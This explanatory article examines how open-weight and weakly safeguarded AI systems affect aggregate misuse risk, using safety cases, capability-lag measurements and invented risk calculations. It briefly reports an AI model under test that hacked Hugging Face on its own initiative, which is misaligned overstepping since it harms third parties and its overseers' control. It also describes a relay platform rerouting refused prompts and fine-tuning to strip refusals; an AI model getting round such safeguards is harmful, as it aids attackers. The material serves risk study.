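# How widely available AI systems with weak safeguards change overall risk

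## What are built-in constraints, and who controls them?

General-purpose AI is software that can write text and computer code, make images and answer questions on a wide range of subjects. Developers distribute it in two broad ways. With a *closed model*, the developer keeps the software on machines it controls and offers it only as a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the trained software, and anyone can download, run and alter it. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish models this way, and OpenAI and Meta have done so with some of theirs. Both kinds usually come with safeguards that limit what the model will help with. They differ in who can loosen those safeguards, which affects the total risk to society as more people hold copies.

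### The same request in two places

In May 2026 a user asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that aimed to make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that a classifier, software that sorts requests by how dangerous they look, blocked the request. Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute, although the application called the researchers civilians. The company banned the accounts and, with partners, took down the relay networks that had carried the requests past its regional restrictions.

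A company that hosts a model has several chances to stop misuse. Requests go to its servers, so it can read and filter them before the model responds. If a request passes the filter, the model may still refuse it because the developer trained it to. A second filter can catch harmful answers that the model gives anyway. Staff can also review the activity afterwards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company detects and investigates misuse, works out who is responsible, bans the accounts, and uses the findings to improve its defences.

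Suppose the user types the same words into an open-weight model on a private computer. The text stays on the machine, where the developer cannot read it, and the model does not need an internet connection, as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains. Nothing filters the request unless the computer's owner has installed a filter and left it on. The model may still refuse, since its trained refusals came with the download, but the owner can remove them. If the model answers, the developer has no account to ban and no log to read. The police might later find the computer, but the developer will probably never learn of the request.

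People can also get around the constraints on hosted models. In the May case, an intermediary platform rerouted prompts that Claude rejected to other models with more permissive safeguards, and its operator later regained access using new identities. Singh also describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers kept this researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, but the work went ahead on weaker ones. Both cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), so they warrant the same caution as any firm's account of its own defences.

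Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure excludes any misuse it missed. A ban doesn't prove bad intent either. The people in the biological cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not assert that they meant harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Still, Anthropic claims that providers can see threats in real-world use that governments cannot, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Nobody has that view of models on private computers, which also makes the harm people do with them harder to count.

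### How a model comes to refuse

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units that loosely resembles a brain. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a *weight*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how *pre-training* sets the weights. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or sound, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later attempts are better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but no settled habits about which requests to decline.

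*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on X-ray images to make it better at reading them. Developers also train models on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training then rewards the kinds of answers they rated highly. In refusal training, workers use these same techniques to show the model which requests to turn down and how, and its weights change until it mostly does so. Refusal is a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and further training can remove it in much the same way that earlier training added it.

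Even while the developer keeps control of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, the model still answers some of them and refuses some innocent ones. Bengio and colleagues report that one initiative collected over 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their own companies' rules. Refusing correctly is hard partly because the right answer can depend on who is asking. A health official and an attacker could use identical words to ask about the weak points in a country's plans against biological attack.

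Most people only use AI models as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. A developer that publishes a model's weights releases the model without the rest of the system.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A *built-in safeguard* is a constraint in the model itself, such as a trained refusal or a gap in the model's knowledge where the developer removed hazardous material from the training data. A *deployment safeguard* is outside the model, and somebody has to operate it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives up by releasing weights, most of which is deployment safeguards.

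| Safeguard | Kind | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous material from training data | Built-in | Stays in each copy; a holder can try to teach the missing material |
| Refusal training | Built-in | Stays in each copy until a holder undoes it |
| "Unlearning", or further training that suppresses a dangerous skill | Built-in | Stays in each copy, though a holder may recover the skill |
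| Filters on requests and answers | Deployment | Lost; the holder can switch them off |
| Monitoring of conversations | Deployment | Lost; the developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks and account bans | Deployment | Lost; running a copy requires no account |
| Rules on acceptable use | Deployment | May survive in a licence, but the developer rarely sees a breach |
| Limits on what an autonomous system can touch, and human approval of its actions | Deployment | Pass to whoever runs the copy |
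| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Deployment | Lost for copies that people already hold |

A developer can package filters with a model's weights. Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but they also call such filters trivial to disable. Built-in safeguards do better because they come with every copy, though someone who has a copy and enough data and patience can undo those too. *Safeguard durability* means how much effort it takes to undo them, which varies.

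Control is also divided among more people when someone modifies a released model and shares the result. This *derivative model* has whatever constraints the modifier chose to leave in. Developers have fine-tuned thousands of derivative text models specifically to disable safeguards. People in several countries may have contributed to one of these models, which makes it hard to say who should answer for any harm.

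### From internal use to full download

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models, from most closed to most open, and downloadable weights are the fifth. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, the company offers it through a single application, such as a chatbot. The third is a programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model through that interface, while the weights stay on the company's servers. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without any.

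Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats whether users can download a model as the critical boundary. If they can't, the developer can still update its filters, cut off a customer, watch for misuse or shut the service down. Once they have downloaded it, the developer can do none of these things. Zhang concedes that this two-way split is crude, since licences and conditional releases blur it. Anthropic's Mythos is an example of a closed model. The company withheld it from general release over cybersecurity concerns and allowed only restricted access.

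The boundary between closed and open models is somewhat less firm than a list of levels suggests. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers tampered with closed models using only the fine-tuning access that customers get. Theft could also take a closed model out of its developer's control, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

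### Weak constraints without open weights

For these reasons, "open-weight" is a poor stand-in for "dangerous". The more useful category is the *weakly constrained system*, meaning an AI system in use whose built-in and deployment safeguards are absent, weak or easily removed. Many open-weight models fit that description once someone runs them, and so do other systems.

A website can host a model and impose hardly any rules. The platform that rerouted prompts Claude had rejected sent them to models with looser safeguards. Popular chatbots have guardrails, but people have still used them to plan mass violence and generate sexual abuse imagery of children, according to WXXI News. A small model on a phone or laptop may be far less capable than the leading systems, but it can run offline, and only its owner decides what people may ask it.

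Narrow tools belong here too, because a system evidently does not need great general ability to cause serious harm. An image generator cannot plan an attack or write a virus, but Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

An *agent* is a model that software connects to tools such as a web browser or a computer's files, so that it can plan and carry out a task with little supervision. The constraints that matter most for agents are a *sandbox*, which restricts what the agent can access, and a person who approves its important steps. A user can connect a closed model to a computer in everyday use, skip both precautions and leave the agent unattended. Even if the model reliably refuses harmful requests, those refusals will not stop it from deleting the wrong files.

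An open-weight model with no dangerous capabilities may need few constraints, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of releasing such models openly may outweigh the added risk. So a system's constraints have to be weighed against its abilities and its *uplift*, which is how much using the system increases a person's chance of causing a given harm. A model with weak constraints provides almost no uplift to a would-be poisoner if it only gives information found in a library book.

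### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An AI system can cause harm through *misuse*, where it helps a person who wants to do damage, or by *accident*, where the system or its user makes a mistake. It can also cause harm through what researchers call *misalignment*, where it acts against its operators' intent by pursuing something they did not ask for.

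*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses similar categories and treats accidents as the easiest to handle. Nobody is trying to defeat the precautions, so standard safety engineering, especially testing, can remove most of the danger. This argument is persuasive for a company with a testing department, but weaker for somebody running a modified copy at home, who may have neither the skill nor the interest to test it.

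Both open and closed models can be misaligned. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked, on its own initiative, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download, as CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) describes. OpenAI, the model's developer, was in charge of it during the test.

Whether a harm counts as misalignment or misuse depends on whose intent is considered. A model can be aligned with the wishes of its developer, its user or society at large, and those wishes can conflict. If an operator removes a model's refusals and then uses it to commit fraud, the harm is misuse, because the model did what its operator wanted. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI systems that reliably follow human goals would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that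 many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think methods without this side effect are possible in principle. If they are right about current techniques, progress against misalignment could leave society more exposed to people with bad aims, particularly where models are deployed without safeguards.

### Why one model does not settle the total

*Aggregate risk* is the expected harm, and the chance of extreme harm, from all systems and all users combined. The definition includes both because many petty frauds and a tiny chance of an epidemic could have the same expected harm, but few people would prepare for them in the same way.

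An assessor can learn only so much about this sum from testing a single model, partly because users refused by one model may try another. A strict model among lax ones therefore reduces the total by less than its refusals would suggest. The same reasoning can favour releasing a new model. If equivalent help is already available, the model may have little *marginal risk*, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Zhang warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

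One model can also affect the risk from another. Attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in a similar closed one. Developers can train a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which spreads abilities even when the teacher's weights stay private. The *capability lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year in February 2026. Defenders' *preparation window* runs from when they learn of a capability until it becomes generally available. The same release could do much more damage if they haven't used that time to prepare.

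Overall risk can also rise substantially through a series of small increases, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Suppose twenty developers release models one after another, and each adds a marginal risk that a sensible reviewer would accept. Each reviewer counts the earlier releases as part of the baseline, so no single decision looks reckless.

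## How does risk add up when many people have access?

To work out the total effect of a series of small increases in risk, analysts estimate how many people want to cause a particular harm, how many of them get useful help from AI, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets this out in six steps. The analyst picks a scenario, breaks it into factors, estimates the risk without AI, and chooses test results that indicate how capable a model is. Experts then judge how those results would change each factor, and a computer combines their answers. The underlying arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

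### From attackers to successes

Take one kind of harm and one class of attacker, say untrained people acting alone. Call the number who make a serious attempt each year *N*. A share of them, *a*, get working assistance from an AI system. Those who get it succeed with probability *p₁*, those who don't succeed with probability *p₀*, and each success does harm *H* on average. Then:

expected successes per year = *N* × [*a* × *p₁* + (1 − *a*) × *p₀*]

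expected harm per year = expected successes × *H*

The analyst does this for every class of attacker and adds up the results. The gap between *p₁* and *p₀* is the uplift. An attacker has "working assistance" only after finding a system, getting it to answer, and receiving an answer good enough to use. Safeguards on AI mostly reduce *a*. Precautions elsewhere in society, such as better-secured computers or faster medical response, reduce the two success chances or *H*.

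The expected number of successes can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. The chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that every attempt fails. If each of *N* independent attempts succeeds with a small probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very close to exp(−*Np*). Since *Np* is the expected number of successes, the chance of at least one success is about 1 − exp(−expected successes).

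In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people attempt a serious attack each year. Each has a 0.001 chance of success with working AI assistance and a 0.0001 chance without it.

| Invented case | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets assistance | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5% get assistance | 0.145 | 13.5% | 77% |
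| 90% get assistance | 0.91 | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% get assistance, but better defence halves both success chances | 0.455 | 37% | 99% |

In the 5% case, the 950 people without assistance still account for about two thirds of the expected successes. Tightening AI safeguards further would help only a little, because it would lower the expected successes to 0.1 at best. In the 90% case, nearly all the risk comes from people with AI assistance. Better defence helps in both cases because it works against attackers with or without AI, but it would have to cut their chances of success more than sixfold to offset the increase from 5% to 90%. This comparison doesn't address whether defenders could do that in time.

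These totals depend heavily on the attackers' skill. Suppose there are also ten trained specialists, each with a 0.02 chance of success a year without AI and 0.03 with it (again, invented figures). Before AI, the specialists produce 0.2 expected successes a year and the 1,000 novices produce 0.1. If everyone gets AI assistance, the specialists produce 0.3 and the novices 1.0. The specialists' share of expected successes falls from two thirds to less than a quarter, although each specialist is still 30 times as likely to succeed as each novice.

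Saying that a model gives "tenfold uplift" is of little use without also saying who gets it. Zhang complains that pre-release assessments routinely omit this, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Analysts usually estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps and multiplying the chances of completing each, because one failed step generally ruins the attempt. Four steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of about 6%. If AI makes one of the four certain, the overall chance only doubles. An attacker who has several routes through a step has better odds at that step. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply both rules in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They also note that AI affects some steps in a biological attack less because those steps are physical, and better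 information does not remove physical barriers.

AI may also change more than an attack's chance of success. Barrett and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). In seven of them, total risk was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of the time. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack each contributed to the increase in some scenarios. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The results are tentative, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest that calculations like the invented one here, in which AI changes only the chance of success, omit part of its effect.

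### Attackers can choose their system

The average refusal rate of the systems on the market is a poor guide to *a*, because attackers can choose which system to use. Suppose there are ten equally capable systems, nine of which refuse 99% of harmful requests while the tenth refuses none. The average refusal rate is 89%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth system gets an answer every time. If the nine strict developers cut their failures tenfold, the average rises to 90% and this attacker is no worse off.

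So the refusal rate that matters is that of the most permissive system capable enough for the job. AI companies accept a version of this. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company says society will be effectively protected only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and Anthropic, which calls safety "a collective action problem". It also follows that the first capable system without safeguards adds a lot of risk, while a second one much like it adds little.

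Skilled people can make models without safeguards easier for everyone else to get. If removing a model's refusals took an expert 200 hours, nearly every novice working alone would be stopped. But if one expert did it and shared the modified copy with 1,000 people, the work would come to 12 minutes per user. If 500 people had the necessary skill, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would is over 99%. These numbers are invented, but modified models of this kind already exist. The person who shares the copy may not intend any harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, make the same point about hosted models, where people who are not attackers may find and share jailbreaks that novices then use.

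However, an assessor who assumes that every attacker finds the ideal system will overestimate *a*. A permissive system may be too weak for the task, or the attacker may not know about it. It may also be too costly, since a large model needs expensive hardware or a rented machine, and renting leaves a payment record. Anthropic's own cases are mixed. The relay platform automatically passed prompts that Claude rejected to looser models. But people often use what they already know, and the bird-flu researcher stayed with Claude even though more permissive systems were available and only Claude's weaker versions would help.

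A model that is too weak to do harm by itself can still add to risk when someone combines it with another. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested models on producing code with a deliberate security flaw. The widest gap was for a pair that succeeded 43% of the time together and less than 3% of the time separately. Another open-weight model succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% in combination. The exact rates deserve little weight because the models are old and an AI model, not a security expert, marked the results. But the strict models failed mostly because they refused, and the permissive ones mostly because they weren't capable enough. Testing either model alone would have missed what the two could do together.

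### Thresholds for one model at a time

Most AI companies' safety policies set a *threshold*, a level of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that models in a family might exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk collectively even if each stays below it. She was writing mainly about the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as devastation directly caused by *an* AI model. A collective catastrophe could come from the combined use that Jones and colleagues tested, or from risk accumulating as automation spreads through many parts of society, even if no single system poses a catastrophic threat.

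Models that each meet a regulator's risk limit could together exceed it. For example, if the limit is 0.1 expected cases of successful misuse a year, twelve models that each add 0.03 would all pass. Together they would add 0.36, which means about a 30% chance of at least one case in any given year.

Adding the twelve models' figures to get 0.36 is about right if each model brings in attackers whom the others did not reach, perhaps because it works in another language or on a cheaper computer. If the models are substitutes and the same people would use any of them, most of those people needed only one, and the true total is closer to 0.03. If the models complement one another, as in the experiment with flawed code, even 0.36 is too low. A threshold applied to one model at a time can't distinguish these cases. The assessor has to look at who uses the models and what for, which is hard when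 most of the copies run on private machines.

### Safeguards as a cost in time

So far *a* has depended only on whether an attacker gets assistance. In practice a determined person can often get past a safeguard eventually, and the safeguard's value lies in the time this takes. Clymer and colleagues built their model on this idea. Their *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) concerns an imaginary company whose hosted assistant could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if it takes more than two weeks.

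The company first asks experts how long such people would persist, and how their chance of success grows with the time they put in. The experts draw one curve for a world without the assistant, then use tests of the model's capabilities to draw a second for a version with no safeguards. Next, the company pays a *red team*, people who attack a system to test it, to get answers out of the guarded version. It records how long they take and adds a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. Moving the second curve to the right by this total gives a third curve, for the guarded version. If it takes 60 days to get round the safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success 60 days later.

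The risk in each world is then

*R* = *n* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *n* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage per success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who puts in time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to go on. The integral is just the average chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. Uplift, in this model, is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

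The numbers in this example are invented. There are 1,000 attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of success. With an unguarded model, the work takes 100 days and 40% of attackers finish, so 4 successes are expected a year. Safeguards add 60 days, which cuts the share who finish to 15% and expected successes to 1.5. Without AI, the work takes 300 days and 2% finish, so expected successes fall to 0.2. Compared with no AI, the guarded model therefore adds 1.3 expected successes a year, and the unguarded model adds 3.8.

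This is a fairer way to judge an imperfect safeguard than asking whether anyone can break it, because someone always can, even though most of the people in the example give up. But the protection disappears quickly if one person can do the 60 days of work for everyone else. Once someone shares a bypass that takes an afternoon, the figure goes back to nearly 4.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a general bypass appearing for a hosted model's safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the company's limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their attacks. A company that responded within a month would stay below the limit. Their safety case depends heavily on that response, which can mean repairing the safeguards or, at worst, restricting access to the model. It covers only hosted models, and a developer who has published the weights cannot respond in this way.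 They also concede that the argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to do serious harm, or where the harm comes within days.

### Release conditions and cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues try to estimate, in dollars, how much the harm differs between one kind of release and another. For each of ten types of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They choose the inputs so that the total without AI is $500 billion a year. That figure comes from an outside estimate of global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

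They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through an API. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and another 20%, or 16 million, with it. If 12% of the additional attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the extra harm is $19.2 billion. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion. The calculation counts only additional attempts, so it leaves out any extra harm from existing criminals who become more effective.

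The last step is to multiply by an exposure factor for the way the developer releases the model.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.0 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.0 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

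The factors for vetted access vary by attacker because a petty criminal will rarely pass an identity check, whereas a state's hackers can pose as a legitimate firm. Anterola and colleagues compare a year's total damage with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, although the law applies it to damage from a single incident. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to bring the yearly total below that figure.

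Anterola and colleagues assumed the factor of two for open weights without a source, so their table is not evidence that open weights double the harm. They call all the exposure factors uncited priors, meaning starting guesses to be replaced with measurements. They also leave out any benefit to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the extra harm from low-skill, high-volume attacks, the public-API figure would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. That is still far above $1 billion, as is the figure they get by starting from the lowest estimate of cybercrime, so their conclusion about public access is more robust than any single row of the table.

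The table gives the harm that only one model enables. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, criminals whom a vetting scheme turns away can use that model instead, and the total harm to society stays near the figure in the top row whatever the careful developer does.

### When one success is enough

Society survives many successful phishing attacks a year. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) considers the opposite extreme, in which the first successful attack destroys a civilisation. It estimates how long civilisations, here or on other planets, might last once biotechnology gives many people the means to destroy them. If *E* people hold the means and each has a probability *P* of using it in a given year, a civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*)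 years.

The expected time until a catastrophe is inversely proportional to the number of people with the means to cause one, even if the average person is very unlikely to do so. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With 1,000 people, the median time until a catastrophe is about 700 years. With 100,000 it is 7 years, and with a million it is just over 8 months. To get back to 700 years with a million people, each of them would have to be a thousand times less likely to cause one.

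This is the same calculation as before with the chance of success set to 1, so the result depends heavily on who counts as a holder. Someone who downloads an AI model does not hold the means in Sotos's sense, because they still have to complete the physical steps, and most people would fail at them. *E* should include only people who could carry out an attack if they chose to, which may be a tiny fraction of a model's users. Sotos's formula also keeps *E* and *P* constant for as long as the civilisation lasts, and it leaves out any defence that might make an attack survivable. The formula is useful for showing how risk grows with the number of holders, but it is very little use for forecasting a date, because nobody knows either parameter.

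### Independent attempts and fixed intent

All of these models treat attempts as independent, but attackers copy one another, use the same modified model and run into the same defences. Sotos remarks that variation in *P* shortens survival. That is true when *P* differs from person to person, though the effect is slight when *P* is small. Variation that comes from something everyone shares lengthens survival.

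In the earlier case with 0.91 expected successes a year, the attempts were independent. If they all depend instead on one common defence with an even chance of working, the expected number of successes is 0.1 if the defence works and 1.72 if it fails. The average is still 0.91, but the chance of at least one success in a year falls from 60% to 46%, while the chance of three or more roughly doubles, from 6% to 12%. Shared causes bunch successes together, so years with none and years with several both become more common. Hospitals and emergency services would probably find that harder to cope with than the same number of successful attacks spread evenly.

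Treating overlapping risks as independent can also make experts' estimates look absurd. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the panel's average chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%, if organisations and governments took no further precautions. If those 18 risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely by 2030. But the categories overlap. An AI system that helps make a biological weapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so a single event might count twice.

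Intent is not fixed either. Clymer and colleagues assume a set number of attempts each year, and their simulation assumes that news of a bypass doesn't prompt more. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Choosing those values is harder if the number of attempts depends on the technology. Anterola and colleagues warn that with fully autonomous attacks, the volume may come to depend much more on what AI can do than on the number of criminals. If each of the 1,000 people in the invented example could make 20 separate attempts a year, the 0.91 would become 18.2. A cybercriminal with automated tools might well manage 20 attempts, but someone who needs a laboratory and several months for each one could not, so a larger *N* is mainly a concern for attacks that software can carry out from start to finish.

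### Guessed inputs and rare disasters

Even the best-documented inputs are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues needed the chance that an AI-assisted criminal takes over a company's network. Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 trial runs on a simulated network, which suggests 60%, though an earlier evaluation had reported 3 out of 10. When they instead multiplied separate estimates for each step of such an attack, they got 8.4%, about one-seventh of the 60% figure. They used the 60% and left the discrepancy as an open question.

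There is even less evidence about biological attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had to combine historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar kinds of event to estimate risk from a model's test results. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical limit for biological risk but concluded that there was too little evidence. Saeri and colleagues say their panel's percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

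When uncertain inputs are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If five numbers are each uncertain by a factor of three either way, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243 in the worst case, and by about 12 even if the errors are independent and partly cancel. To account for this, Murray and colleagues turn the experts' estimates into ranges and run a *Monte Carlo* simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the ranges and reports the spread of results. The spread shows how uncertain the experts are, but the method can't correct a mistake they all share.

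Bad inputs generally distort estimates of relative risk less than estimates of total risk. In the invented example, going from 5% to 90% assistance multiplies expected successes by 6.3 whether there are 1,000 attackers or 50, because the number of attackers cancels out. An analyst who doesn't know how many would-be attackers exist can still estimate the relative change in risk from wider access, as long as the ratio between the chances of success with and without assistance is roughly right and wider access doesn't itself create attackers.

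The average harm per success, *H*, is the hardest input to learn from experience because harm can be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few enormous events make up most of the total. Suppose 999 in 1,000 successful attacks kill nobody and the other one kills a million people. The average is then 1,000 deaths per success. At 0.91 successes a year, the expected toll is 910 deaths a year, but the median wait for the first death is about 760 years, so an estimate of *H* based on a century of records would most likely be zero.

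The cybercrime model shows how easily the risk of the worst attacks can be overlooked. About 73% of the model's extra harm comes from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing. Attacks on critical infrastructure and attacks on a national scale together add only about $10 million a year, because Anterola and colleagues assume that very few people attempt them, that AI adds few attempts, and that almost all of those fail. These assumptions may be right, but a reviewer who ranked precautions by total extra harm would spend nearly everything on fraud, and would be relying on the estimates with the least evidence to justify spending so little on the worst attacks.

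## How fast do dangerous capabilities reach weakly constrained systems?

An attacker turned away by careful companies can wait for a capable model that will help, and the best open-weight models improve every few months. So restricting a dangerous capability mainly delays attackers until open-weight models catch up. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put this capability lag at three to ten months, depending on the subject and how researchers measure it.

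### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper over time. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computation, or "compute", per dollar and researchers found training methods that needed less of it. Pilz and colleagues call the combined result *compute efficiency*.

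Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *h*(*i*), and the training method turns the operations into performance:

performance = *f*(*h*(*i*))

As both functions improve with time, a fixed level of performance takes less money, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). A fixed sum also buys more performance, so the developers with the most money can reach levels nobody has reached before (the *performance effect*).

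Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor such as OpenAI, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A dangerous capability, X, appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, which nobody can afford at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches that level first. By the time the company with a moderate budget reaches it, the large investor has gone well past X and may have found a second dangerous capability, Y. Later still, the individual can afford to train a model with X.

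The model doesn't give dates, but a rough calculation shows what it implies. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. If costs always fell tenfold every two years and everyone's budget stayed the same, then

delay in years = 2 × log₁₀(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget)

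A company with a tenth of the leader's budget would be two years behind, and a person with a hundred-thousandth of it ten years behind.

In practice the individual doesn't have to wait ten years, because the simple version of the model assumes that people use only AI systems they train themselves. If the moderate company publishes its weights, the individual gets X the same day, after two years instead of ten. Open release therefore shortens the wait most for the people with the least money, who only have to wait until the first capable developer publishes.

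Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the companies that invest the most, which gives governments a short list to watch. They allow for exceptions, because some specialised systems need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3. A developer well behind the leading companies could build a dangerous biological tool on that scale, and then there might be no lag between those companies and others in having the capability.

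### What the measurements found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need deep expertise. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

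Short tasks don't show whether a model can complete a whole attack, so AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders. From both kinds of test, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

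AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates models on a common scale based on which tasks they solve. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older, on general ability, and Claude Opus 4.6, four months older, on cyber. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. Because the two institutes used different tests, their agreement gives slightly more confidence in that comparison.

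Models with similar average performance can still differ in reliability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. In one set of long attack scenarios, it often completed the early stages but never finished a scenario.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures general ability with an index that combines many *benchmarks*, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three in the group's earlier estimate. In October 2026 the group applied a similar index to cyber skills alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's newer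 GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

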